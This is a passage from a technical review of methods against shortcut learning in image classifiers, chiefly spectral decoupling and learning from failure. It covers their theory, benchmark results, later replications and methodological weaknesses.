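The matrix $US^2U^\top$ couples the examples. Its entry in row $i$ and column $k$ measures how much the pull of example $k$ raises the margin of example $i$. The off-diagonal entries are generally nonzero, but they are all zero if every feature is equally strong or if every feature belongs to a single example.

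The theorem on starvation covers a case with two examples and two features, where each feature belongs almost entirely to one example:

$$m_1 = \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,z_1 - \delta z_2, \qquad m_2 = \delta z_1 + \sqrt{1-\delta^2}\,z_2$$

Example 2 depends mainly on feature 2, but feature 1 also contributes a little, by the small amount $\delta$. If feature 1 is the stronger of the two, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

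As feature 1 grows stronger, it raises the margin of example 2. That example then contributes less to the gradient, which slows the learning of feature 2. The proof keeps only the terms of first order in $\delta$ and uses an approximation that is accurate when the missing probabilities are small. The effect is proportional to $\delta$ and disappears when both features are equally strong, so starvation occurs only with both an overlap and a difference in strength.

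Pezeshki and colleagues also ran a demonstration with a larger overlap, replacing $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$ with 0.8 and $\delta$ with 0.6. They held $s_2$ at 2 and raised $s_1$ from 2 to 6. According to the equations with $\lambda = 1$, the response to the first feature grows from 1.46 to 3.62, while the response to the second falls from 0.21 to 0.16.

### How the penalty removes it

Spectral decoupling replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the logits:

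$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-m_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$$

In the linear model $\lVert\hat{y}\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert SV^\top\theta\rVert^2$, so the penalty on moving along a direction grows with the square of that feature's strength. The formula for the best weights gains a factor of $S^{-2}$, and the coupling matrix cancels:

$$US^2S^{-2}U^\top = UU^\top = I$$

What remains is

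$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Each missing probability now evolves independently of the others. In the two-feature demonstration, raising $s_1$ no longer changes the response to either feature.

Setting the right-hand side to zero shows where an example comes to rest. Since $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$ is the margin, the condition is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = \lambda m$$

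With $\lambda = 0.1$, the margin settles near 1.63, which gives the correct class a probability of 84%. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it settles near 3.36, which raises that probability to 97%. With no penalty, a network that can classify every example correctly keeps increasing its margins without limit, though more and more slowly.

Pezeshki and colleagues also explain the method without algebra. Midway through training, a network can reduce its loss on an example either by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The first option also raises the logits of every other example with that feature, which increases the penalty, so training favours learning a new feature.

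### What the proof leaves open

The cancellation holds for any number of examples and any amount of coupling, but only in the linear model. The theorem on starvation covers only two classes and two weakly coupled features, though Pezeshki and colleagues sketch an extension to more classes. They also point out that the equation for $\alpha$ describes a different path to the solution than the one ordinary training takes. For ordinary networks, whose weights change a lot during training, they rely on experiments.

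There is also a gap between giving every example the same margin and using the right feature. The linear model with two inputs from the previous section makes this easy to see. Its core input is $\beta_c y$ and its spurious input is $\beta_s a$, where $y$ is the label and $a$ the spurious feature. If the two always agree in training, every example has the margin

$$m = \beta_c\theta_c + \beta_s\theta_s$$

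and any split between the two terms fits equally well. Gradient descent from zero moves the two weights in proportion to $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$. If the spurious input is three times as strong, it therefore supplies 90% of the margin, with or without the penalty on the logits. The penalty makes the model less confident, but the model still misclassifies every bias-conflicting example.

The result changes if the training data includes some bias-conflicting examples. Their margin is $\beta_c\theta_c - \beta_s\theta_s$. The penalised loss is lowest when both kinds of example have the same margin, which requires $\theta_s = 0$. In this small model, spectral decoupling would therefore remove the shortcut completely, however rare the bias-conflicting examples are. Weight decay would leave some weight on the spurious feature as long as most examples are bias-aligned.

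A large network can also equalise the margins by continuing to use the shortcut and memorising the exceptions, and the proof does not rule this out. Squared-error loss also drives every example towards a fixed output, and Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that it makes networks more robust by avoiding gradient starvation.

### Two moons and altered photographs

The simplest experiment in *Gradient Starvation* uses points in a plane forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two versions of the data. In the first, no straight line separated the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. In the second, they moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a nearly vertical line just fit between them. The network then learned that line, which ignored the vertical coordinate and ran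 very close to some of the points.

This did not change with longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation, or a different optimiser or architecture. With spectral decoupling, the network learned a curved boundary again, farther from the points. The task has no spurious feature, so the experiment is evidence that the penalty can make a network use a second feature, but not that it can make a network favour good features over bad ones.

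To measure how far photographs were from the boundary, the team used adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to change the network's answer. They trained a small convolutional network on the undamaged photographs of CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object instead of ten.

| Dataset | Training | Unaltered photographs | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.8% | 30.1% |
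| CIFAR-10 | Spectral decoupling | 92.9% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 69.2% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Spectral decoupling | 70.5% | 24.9% |

These gains may partly reflect a weak attack. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and a penalty on the logits can make that direction misleading. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this with logit squeezing, an earlier defence that also penalises large logits. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 27.0% of the altered images correctly under the usual ten-step attack, but only 1.7% when the attack used 400 steps and 100 random starting points. On handwritten digits, accuracy with the same kind of defence fell from 70.6% to 5.0%.

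Some of the robustness may be real, since *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that logit squeezing mostly hides the gradient but slightly improves robustness against attacks that do not use gradients. Pezeshki and colleagues report results only for projected gradient descent, so the network's accuracy against the strongest possible changes of that size is at most the 67.7% they report.

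### Coloured digits

The most direct test of shortcut learning uses the two-class coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, where colour matches the label more often than shape does in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. Pezeshki and colleagues pooled the two parts of the training data and compared spectral decoupling with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx), which both require knowing which part each image comes from.

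| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Standard training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Spectral decoupling matched the two methods that had more information, but Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings of all the methods by their accuracy on the test data. This matters most for spectral decoupling because the pooled training data contains no evidence that shape is the core feature, as the counterexample of Lin and colleagues shows. Choosing the settings on the test data supplied that information. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge this tuning and present the result only as a sign that the penalty gives some control over which features a network learns.

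One of these settings is when the penalty begins. The team trained the network normally for the first 450 of its 2,000 steps, then switched the penalty on. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, step 450 was also when the network started to overfit in the ordinary sense, so it might be possible to find the right moment without looking at the test data. They do not report testing this.

To find out what the networks had learned, the team tested them on images with the digit, the colour or both removed. On blank images that showed only the misleading colour, the standard network and the network with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, which means that both had learned the colour rule. The network with spectral decoupling was less confident, with a prediction entropy of 0.41 compared with 0.00 for the standard network, where zero means certainty. The network trained with IRM scored 49.6% on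 the same images, which means that it had learned to ignore colour.

When the images showed both the digit and the misleading colour, the standard network scored 23.9% and the network with spectral decoupling scored 67.2%. Apparently that network had also learned shape, and it relied on colour less, so colour no longer outweighed shape.

Pezeshki and colleagues regard this as the intended result. They borrow the example of a chess book that marks the best move in each diagram with a red arrow. Noticing the arrows does no harm as long as the reader also learns to play chess. But the shortcut stays in the network and can still determine the answer when the core feature is faint or missing.

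### A repeat from different starting points

Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, repeated the coloured-digit test from several starting points. They too chose the settings by test accuracy.

| Starting point | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 27.3% | 49.8% |
| Weights after a period of standard training | 27.3% | 65.5% |
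| Features from several rounds of training | 43.4% | 69.8% |
| The same features, frozen | 35.6% | 70.4% |

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, spectral decoupling did no better than guessing when training started from random weights. It needed a period of standard training first, and its results depended on how long that period lasted, as did those of the other methods in the comparison. The penalty may have been too strong at the start. Zhang and colleagues tried strengths between 10 and 1,000, while Pezeshki and colleagues had used 0.00002. The two programs may scale the penalty differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a strength of 10, taken literally, would hold every margin near 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 51%.

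The results in the last two rows use a procedure that trains networks in rounds, forces each round to learn features that the earlier rounds missed, and then combines all the features in one network. Starting from these features, spectral decoupling came close to the 72.1% reached by a network trained without colour. This suggests that the penalty is better at balancing features a network already has than at finding new ones.

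Zhang and colleagues also started from a network that already relied on shape alone. Spectral decoupling moved this network away from the correct solution and lowered its test accuracy, whereas a penalty that favoured the core feature should have left it unchanged. The same happened with other penalty methods. Most of those became stable when they started from the frozen features, but spectral decoupling still drifted, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its pressure on the size of the logits.

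Another of their tests is more favourable to spectral decoupling. They changed the noise so that shape predicted the label better than colour did. A method that always looks for the second-easiest feature fell from 70.9% to 51.0%, while spectral decoupling with frozen features scored 81.9%, ten points above standard training. Because its penalty balances features instead of avoiding the easiest one, spectral decoupling can still do well when the core feature is also the best predictor.

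### The version with four settings

For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues changed the penalty. It no longer pulls the logits towards zero but towards a target $\gamma$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat{y}-\gamma\rVert^2$$

Each class has its own $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, so there are four numbers to tune. The search gave $\lambda = 0.088$ and $\gamma = 0.44$ for the larger class, and $\lambda = 0.012$ and $\gamma = 2.5$ for the smaller one, people with blond hair. This version was more than twice as accurate as standard training on the worst group.

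The target changes where the margins settle. For an example with a positive label, the condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+e^m} = \lambda(m-\gamma)$$

With $\lambda = 0.012$, a target of 2.5 raises the resting margin from about 3.2 to 4.0. The four settings therefore let a researcher require more confidence for one class than for the other. Pezeshki and colleagues introduced them because the classes differ so much in size, so part of the benefit may come from correcting that imbalance rather than from decoupling features. The earlier algebra also shows that the new penalty decouples the examples, but it doesn't determine what the targets should be.

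### Tissue slides from another hospital

In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) went beyond benchmarks and tested whether the method helps a cancer detector work on slides from another hospital. Laboratories stain tissue differently and scanners differ in sharpness, so a detector that works on slides from one hospital can fail on slides from another.

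Pohjonen and colleagues used digital slides from 30 patients at Helsinki University Hospital who had their prostates removed in 2014 and 2015. They kept five patients for testing and four for choosing the settings, and trained on the rest. They cut the slides into small tiles, about 10% of which contained cancer, and trained an EfficientNet-b0 network to recognise the cancerous ones. One version used ordinary weight decay and the other used spectral decoupling with a single setting, $\lambda = 0.01$. They trained each version five times on randomly altered copies of the tiles, a common way to make networks more robust.

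They tested the networks on four sets of slides. Two came from the held-out patients, one for each of two scanners. The third came from 60 patients who had surgery at the same hospital in 2019 and 2020, and the fourth came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy more on sets further from the training data, with gains of 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points from nearest to furthest.

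Much of the difference at Radboud seems to come from the stains. When the team adjusted the colours of the Dutch slides to match those from Helsinki, the networks with weight decay improved by 7.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than the networks with spectral decoupling did on the unadjusted slides. When the team degraded the Helsinki slides, spectral decoupling improved results by up to 12.4 points for heavy blurring and up to 8.5 points for a weaker pink stain, but it did not help with a weaker blue stain.

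These are useful gains from one extra line of code, and the team chose $\lambda$ on Helsinki slides without using the Dutch ones. But only one test set, with 5,655 tiles, came from another hospital. The comparison also somewhat favoured spectral decoupling, because the team tried six values of $\lambda$ but only one of weight decay.

The same team built a test with a known shortcut. They added 16 small squares to 25% of the benign training tiles but only 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so the squares were associated with healthy tissue. In the test set, every cancerous tile had squares and no benign tile did.

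| Training | Accuracy | Share of cancerous tiles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| Spectral decoupling, four settings | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, squares on all training tiles | 87.5% | 83.2% |

Spectral decoupling closed more than half of the gap to the networks without a shortcut, but only in the version with four settings and only after an extensive search on the test set itself. The simple penalty with one setting did not help. Pohjonen and colleagues report that even small changes to the chosen values reduced accuracy significantly. A hospital that did not know about the shortcut would have had no such test set to search on.

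Their last experiment involved a real shortcut. They trained one set of networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using positive and negative images from the same group of hospitals. For a second set, they added more than 100,000 negative images from a single hospital in Valencia, so that recognising the hospital became an easy way to identify a negative case. They tested both sets on images from elsewhere and scored them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

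The networks got worse when trained on more than ten times as much data. The area fell from 0.812 to 0.747 for one method and from 0.778 to 0.711 for the other. The published paper attributes the higher scores to weight decay where it lists the numbers, but to spectral decoupling in the statistical tests and the figure caption. Either way, both methods lost about the same amount, and Pohjonen and colleagues conclude that spectral decoupling did not prevent the shortcut. They still recommend it for every neural network in clinical use, but the evidence better supports their other recommendation, to remove obvious correlations from the training data.

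The settings in these experiments vary widely, as does the data behind them.

| Experiment | Settings | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\lambda = 0.01$ | Average accuracy on unaltered and altered images |
| CIFAR-100 | $\lambda = 0.05$ | The same |
| Two-class coloured digits | $\lambda = 0.00002$, from step 450 | Test data |
| CelebA | Two values each of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ | Worst-group accuracy |
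| Prostate slides | $\lambda = 0.01$ | Slides from the training hospital |
| Slides with added squares | Two values each of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ | Test data |
| Chest X-rays | Two values each of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ | Images like the training data |

In both tests with an artificial shortcut, the method's settings were tuned on data in which the shortcut failed. With the chest X-rays, Pohjonen and colleagues had a strong shortcut and only ordinary data for tuning, and spectral decoupling did not remove the network's reliance on the shortcut.

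### The same penalty in other work

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a penalty of the same form for a different purpose and found that it made a network's features less useful for other tasks. If spectral decoupling makes networks learn more features, we would expect the opposite. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and the penalty raised accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%. They then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its features for new tasks. There, the penalty lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 48.3% on car models, from 55.4% to 48.1% on bird species, and from 74.6% to 68.1% on dishes of food.

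Kornblith and colleagues found that the penalty mainly changed the last layers, where images of the same class became more alike. This helps with the original classes but discards details that another task may need. When they retrained the whole network on each new task, the difference in performance disappeared. Their results show that a penalty on the logits can improve accuracy while making the final features less useful for other tasks. This does not refute Pezeshki and colleagues, because ImageNet does not test for a particular shortcut and Kornblith and colleagues tuned the penalty for accuracy on it.

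Spectral decoupling has had modest success on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. *Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2024) reports average accuracies of 81.9% for spectral decoupling, 80.9% for IRM and 79.8% for standard training. Most of the gain over standard training came from paintings, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.2%. On photographs it rose by only half a percentage point.

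Recent comparisons of methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts often omit spectral decoupling. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares its method with Group DRO, the two-round method of Liu and colleagues, and several ways of altering the training images. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists fifteen competing methods, but not spectral decoupling. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) focuses on methods that try to separate medical information from misleading information in a network's features. As a result, there is little evidence on how the original penalty performs with current networks.

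Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) use a related idea in *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, which studies networks that learn from images without labels. They trace the reliance on spurious features to the dominant singular directions of the learned features, which a network starts to depend on early in training. Their explanation resembles the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues, but it concerns directions in the learned features rather than in the effects of the weights on the logits.

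*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses gradient starvation to explain why transformers, the networks behind current language models, learn grammar before meaning. It approximates the loss by a quadratic function that curves steeply in the directions that matter for grammar and gently in those that matter for meaning. The steep directions dominate the gradient, so the network learns grammar faster. This is a weaker form of starvation than the original. In a quadratic approximation, each of these directions improves independently, so learning grammar faster doesn't slow the learning of meaning, whereas in the theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues, a stronger first feature reduces how much the network ends up using the second.

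## How does learning from failure work?

Unlike spectral decoupling, learning from failure trains a second network, the biased network, whose errors determine how much weight each training example gets.

The idea of using one network to correct another predates Nam and colleagues' method. RUBi, a 2019 method for answering questions about images, uses a helper network that receives only the question. Bahng and colleagues' patch-based method, ReBias, is another example. Researchers must know what the shortcut looks like to build such a helper, whereas Nam and colleagues assume only that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature.

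Their two networks train side by side, repeating four steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Update the biased network with a loss that plays down the examples it finds hard.
3. Compare the two networks' losses on each example to give it a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Update the main network with cross-entropy, multiplied by these weights.

After training, only the main network makes predictions.

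### A loss that plays down hard examples

The biased network minimises generalised cross-entropy:

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct class and $q$ is a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced this loss for a different purpose, to keep networks from learning wrong labels. As $q$ approaches 0, it turns into ordinary cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it equals $1-p$, which resists wrong labels well but makes learning very slow. On the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, a network with the $q = 1$ loss never exceeded 38.29% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.92% after seven. Nam and colleagues took over the compromise value $q = 0.7$ from Zhang and Sabuncu.

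The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient times $p^q$. Since an example's pull under cross-entropy is $1-p$, the two losses compare as follows at $q = 0.7$:

| Probability of the correct class | Pull with cross-entropy | Share kept ($p^{0.7}$) | Pull with generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4% | 0.039 |
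| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.0079 |

Easy examples don't pull any harder than before. The loss works by silencing the hard ones.

The network in the earlier example has learned the colour rule and gives 99% probability to the digit that goes with the colour and about 0.1% to each of the others. Suppose 99 of every 100 images are bias-aligned. With cross-entropy, those 99 images have a combined pull of 0.99 and the single bias-conflicting image has a pull of 0.999, so about half of the total pushes the network away from the shortcut. Generalised cross-entropy reduces the pull of the bias-conflicting image to about 0.009, less than 1% of the total, so training does little to push the network to learn anything beyond colour.

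At the start of training, however, the network assigns a probability of about 0.1 to every image's label, so every image keeps the same 20% of its gradient. The loss therefore reinforces whichever feature the network learns first, whether or not it is the shortcut.

### Weights from two losses

The main network learns from the same images with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has the weight

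$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's cross-entropy loss on the image and $\ell_D$ is the main network's. Nam and colleagues call this the relative difficulty score.

| Situation | Biased network's loss | Main network's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| Bias-aligned image, shortcut learned | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Bias-conflicting image, core feature partly learned | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
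| Bias-conflicting image, core feature learned | 3 | 0.1 | 0.97 |

In the two middle rows, the bias-conflicting image counts 38 times as much as the bias-aligned one. Each image's loss fluctuates during training, so Nam and colleagues use a running average of it, with a decay rate of 0.7.

The formula itself has no setting to tune. Nam and colleagues tried replacing it with the rule from RUBi, which adjusts the main network's predictions instead of weighting examples. Accuracy on coloured digits with 99% bias-aligned images was then 52.4%, barely above standard training.

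### Results on digits and damaged photographs

Nam and colleagues tested the method on their balanced test sets and averaged three runs. For the photographs they used a 20-layer ResNet.

| Dataset | Bias-aligned share | Standard training | Learning from failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 95% | 77.63% | 85.39% | 84.50% |
| Colored MNIST | 99% | 50.34% | 74.01% | 71.33% |
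| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 35.34% | 63.39% | 59.67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weather and others | 95% | 45.24% | 59.95% | 53.15% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weather and others | 99% | 22.72% | 41.37% | 32.11% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, noise and blur | 99% | 20.71% | 41.29% | 39.57% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, noise and blur | 99.5% | 17.37% | 34.11% | 34.25% |

These gains are large but leave much of the problem unsolved. Without a shortcut in the data, these networks reach 96.4% on the digits and about 80% on the weather-damaged photographs. Learning from failure closes a little under half of the gap to those figures on the digits at 99.5%, and about a third on the photographs at 99%.

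Learning from failure uses no labels for colour or damage, yet it beats Group DRO in every row of the table except the last. Group DRO might have done better with different training, though. It needs early stopping or a strong penalty on the weights, whereas Nam and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes and mention no such penalty. Group DRO also optimises for the worst group, while the table shows unbiased accuracy.

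The gains come at a price that unbiased accuracy hides. Nam and colleagues also report accuracy on the bias-conflicting images alone, from which accuracy on the bias-aligned ones follows. For Colored MNIST with 99% bias-aligned training images, the result is:

| Method | Bias-aligned test images | Bias-conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.9% | 44.8% |
| Learning from failure | 72.4% | 74.2% |
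| Group DRO | 87.1% | 69.6% |

The main network no longer relies on colour, but it also recognises digits much less accurately than this kind of network can. On new images with the same mix as the training data, its accuracy would be about 72%, compared with more than 99% for standard training. It learned mostly from about 600 bias-conflicting images and made little use of the other 59,400. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the colours will be misleading when people use the model.

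Other teams have confirmed the gains on these two kinds of data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, measured a rise in accuracy from 34.8% to 63.6% on coloured digits with 99.5% bias-aligned images. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, measured a rise from 80.2% to 93.4% using a convolutional network and coloured backgrounds. On damaged photographs with 99% bias-aligned images, their accuracy rose from 34.6% to 53.4%.

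Learning from failure helps less when the shortcut fails more often in training, and it can even reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues also tested it on a set of face photographs in which age and gender are correlated. When 1% of the training photographs broke this correlation, the method raised accuracy from 61.0% to 69.2%. When 5% did, it lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 79.8%.

### Action photographs and speech

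Nam and colleagues wanted a more realistic test than coloured digits, so they built Biased Action Recognition, or BAR, from photographs of six actions. In the 1,941 training images, each action takes place in its typical setting: climbing on rock walls, diving underwater, fishing at the water's surface, racing on paved tracks, throwing on playing fields and pole vaulting against the sky. The 654 test images show the same actions in other settings, such as climbing on ice. Paid online workers sorted the photographs.

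A ResNet-18 pretrained on other photographs reached 51.85% accuracy on the BAR test images with standard training, 59.74% with ReBias and 62.98% with learning from failure. Nam and colleagues did not run Group DRO, which needs labels for each image's setting, and BAR has none.

The gain on BAR is puzzling because Nam and colleagues say their method needs some bias-conflicting examples in the training data, yet they built BAR's training set to contain none. The workers who screened the images may have let a few through. Nam and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that the method gives relatively hard images more weight in training. If so, the gain is not evidence that the biased network exposed the shortcut.

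The gain also failed to reappear in later work:

| Comparison | Standard training | Learning from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| Do and colleagues, same division of the images | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| Lee and colleagues, 1% bias-conflicting training images | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| Lee and colleagues, 5% bias-conflicting training images | 82.5% | 83.0% |

Do and colleagues got almost the same score for learning from failure as Nam and colleagues did, but their standard network was nearly 17 points better. The original gain on BAR therefore seems to come mostly from a weak baseline. (Nam and colleagues also report gains on CelebA, which later comparisons dispute.)

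A recent test outside image recognition found small effects. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 methods for recognising emotions in speech. The researchers skewed the training data so that some emotions came almost entirely from men and others from women, at a ratio of 20 to 1. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the system recognised an emotion that was present, combined over all emotions. They used podcast recordings and acted speech, each with two pretrained speech models, WavLM and XLSR.

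| Method | Podcasts, WavLM | Acted speech, WavLM | Podcasts, XLSR | Acted speech, XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Learning from failure | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting with gender labels | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Learning from failure hardly changed overall accuracy, so *EMO-Debias* counts it among the most robust methods. But simple reweighting with gender labels narrowed the gap far more. On the podcasts, reweighting lowered WavLM's F1 score, a measure that balances missed emotions against false alarms, from 0.43 to 0.37.

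### How biased does the biased network have to be?

To test whether the special loss matters, Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy and left everything else unchanged. With 99% bias-aligned images, almost all of the benefit disappeared:

| Dataset | Standard training | Ordinary cross-entropy in the biased network | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.34% | 49.90% | 74.01% |
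| Corrupted CIFAR-10, weather and others | 22.72% | 25.15% | 41.37% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, noise and blur | 20.71% | 22.90% | 41.29% |

A network trained with cross-entropy also learns part of the core feature. On the digits, it classifies almost half of the bias-conflicting test images correctly, while the network trained with generalised cross-entropy does little better than guessing. As the biased network's loss on a bias-conflicting image falls, so does that image's weight. If the loss falls from 3 to 0.25 while the main network's loss stays at 1, the weight drops from 0.75 to 0.20.

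Lee and colleagues found that even generalised cross-entropy does not keep the biased network fully biased. They then separated the effect of the loss from that of the data by returning to ordinary cross-entropy in the biased network and using labels for the spurious feature to remove bias-conflicting images from its training data. The main network still trained on the full dataset.

| Bias-aligned images kept for the biased network | Bias-conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | Faces |
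|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% |

With four fifths of the bias-conflicting images removed, the method scored higher on the digits than the 76.8% that Lee and colleagues measured with generalised cross-entropy and the full data. The method therefore depends on the biased network not learning the core feature, and the special loss is only one way to achieve this. The last row shows that the biased network also needs enough bias-aligned images to learn the shortcut properly. The experiment helps explain the method but isn't a practical alternative, because anyone who had labels for the bias-conflicting images could use Group DRO or reweighting directly.

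### What the weights should be

Do and colleagues approach the weights as a problem in statistics. In their analysis, an image with label $y$ and spurious feature $b$ should have the weight

$$\frac{1}{P(y \mid b)}$$

where $P(y \mid b)$ is the share of training images with feature $b$ that have label $y$. Suppose that 99.5% of the red images show a three and that the other nine digits share the remaining 0.5% equally. If every red image is weighted by the inverse of its digit's share, all ten digits count equally among the red images, and red no longer indicates a three.

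Without labels for colour, nobody can compute these shares directly. But a network that relies only on colour would give the label of a red three a probability of 99.5%, so its output can be used as an estimate of $P(y \mid b)$. The biased network's purpose is therefore to estimate how well the spurious feature predicts the label. The estimate is wrong as soon as the network also uses the digit's shape.

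Without a cap, the formula gives each bias-conflicting image in this example about 1,800 times the weight of a bias-aligned one. Do and colleagues capped the weights, and in their test at this ratio, a cap of 200 gave the best accuracy on bias-conflicting images. Bias-aligned images are 199 times as common, so this cap gives the two kinds of image almost the same total weight.

The formula of Nam and colleagues has no such target. Its ratio is 38 in the earlier example and varies with the losses, but the formula does not account for how rare the bias-conflicting images are.

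In the learning curves of Do and colleagues, both networks start with similar losses, so all weights begin near 0.5 and the main network can learn from every image. The weights then shift towards the bias-conflicting images. On the coloured digits, this shift later reverses, because the biased network starts to learn shape and its loss on bias-conflicting images falls faster than its loss on the others. The main network's accuracy on bias-conflicting images rises and then falls, while its accuracy on bias-aligned images does the opposite. On the damaged photographs, the core feature is harder to learn, and the weights keep shifting towards the bias-conflicting images.

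More bias-conflicting examples make this problem worse. When 5% of the digits were bias-conflicting, a network trained with generalised cross-entropy classified about 90% of the balanced test images correctly after ten passes through the data, so it could no longer serve as a biased network. With their own weighting method, Do and colleagues got the best results on these digits by stopping the biased network after one or two passes. On the damaged photographs with 0.5% or 1% bias-conflicting images, the best stopping point was between 60 and 160 passes. Learning from failure never stops training its biased network, so it can't adapt to this difference.

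The biased network can also break down entirely. Do and colleagues saw this in a small convolutional network without batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal signals during training. Its cross-entropy loss jumped into the hundreds on both kinds of image and never came back down. The weights of the bias-aligned images then rose towards 1, when they should have been close to 0.

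They suspect that such collapses explain why published scores for the method differ so much. On coloured digits with 99.5% bias-aligned images, teams using plain networks reported 52.5% and 63.9%, while teams using convolutional networks and batch normalisation reported 90.3% and 91.4%. But convolutional networks are better at recognising digits anyway, so collapses may not explain most of the difference.

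### Testing the assumptions

Nam and colleagues assume that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature, and that the training data includes some examples where the two disagree. They describe the first assumption as a yes-or-no judgement, which takes much less work than labelling every image. Their swap experiment supports this assumption for colours and image damage. A theorem in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* also supports it for very wide networks, provided that the spurious feature is common and strong enough. The network then learns this feature faster at first, so an example's loss depends mainly on whether the shortcut predicts its label correctly. Learning from failure relies on this pattern, although it makes the loss harder to use for finding informative examples.

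The assumption fails when a network learns both features side by side, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments on features with several levels of difficulty. They tested two methods that rely on early errors, including the two-round method of Liu and colleagues, on such features and on joined images whose two halves are both fairly hard. They then compared the examples each method selected with the true bias-conflicting ones. The overlap (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either) stayed below 0.5, and giving more weight to the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues did not include learning from failure in this test, but they list it among the methods that depend on the same assumption.

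As for the second assumption, accuracy on coloured digits falls from 85.4% with about 3,000 bias-conflicting examples to 63.4% with about 300. If there are none, the two features predict the label equally well, and a high loss in the biased network can only mean that an image is hard for some other reason.

### Wrong labels

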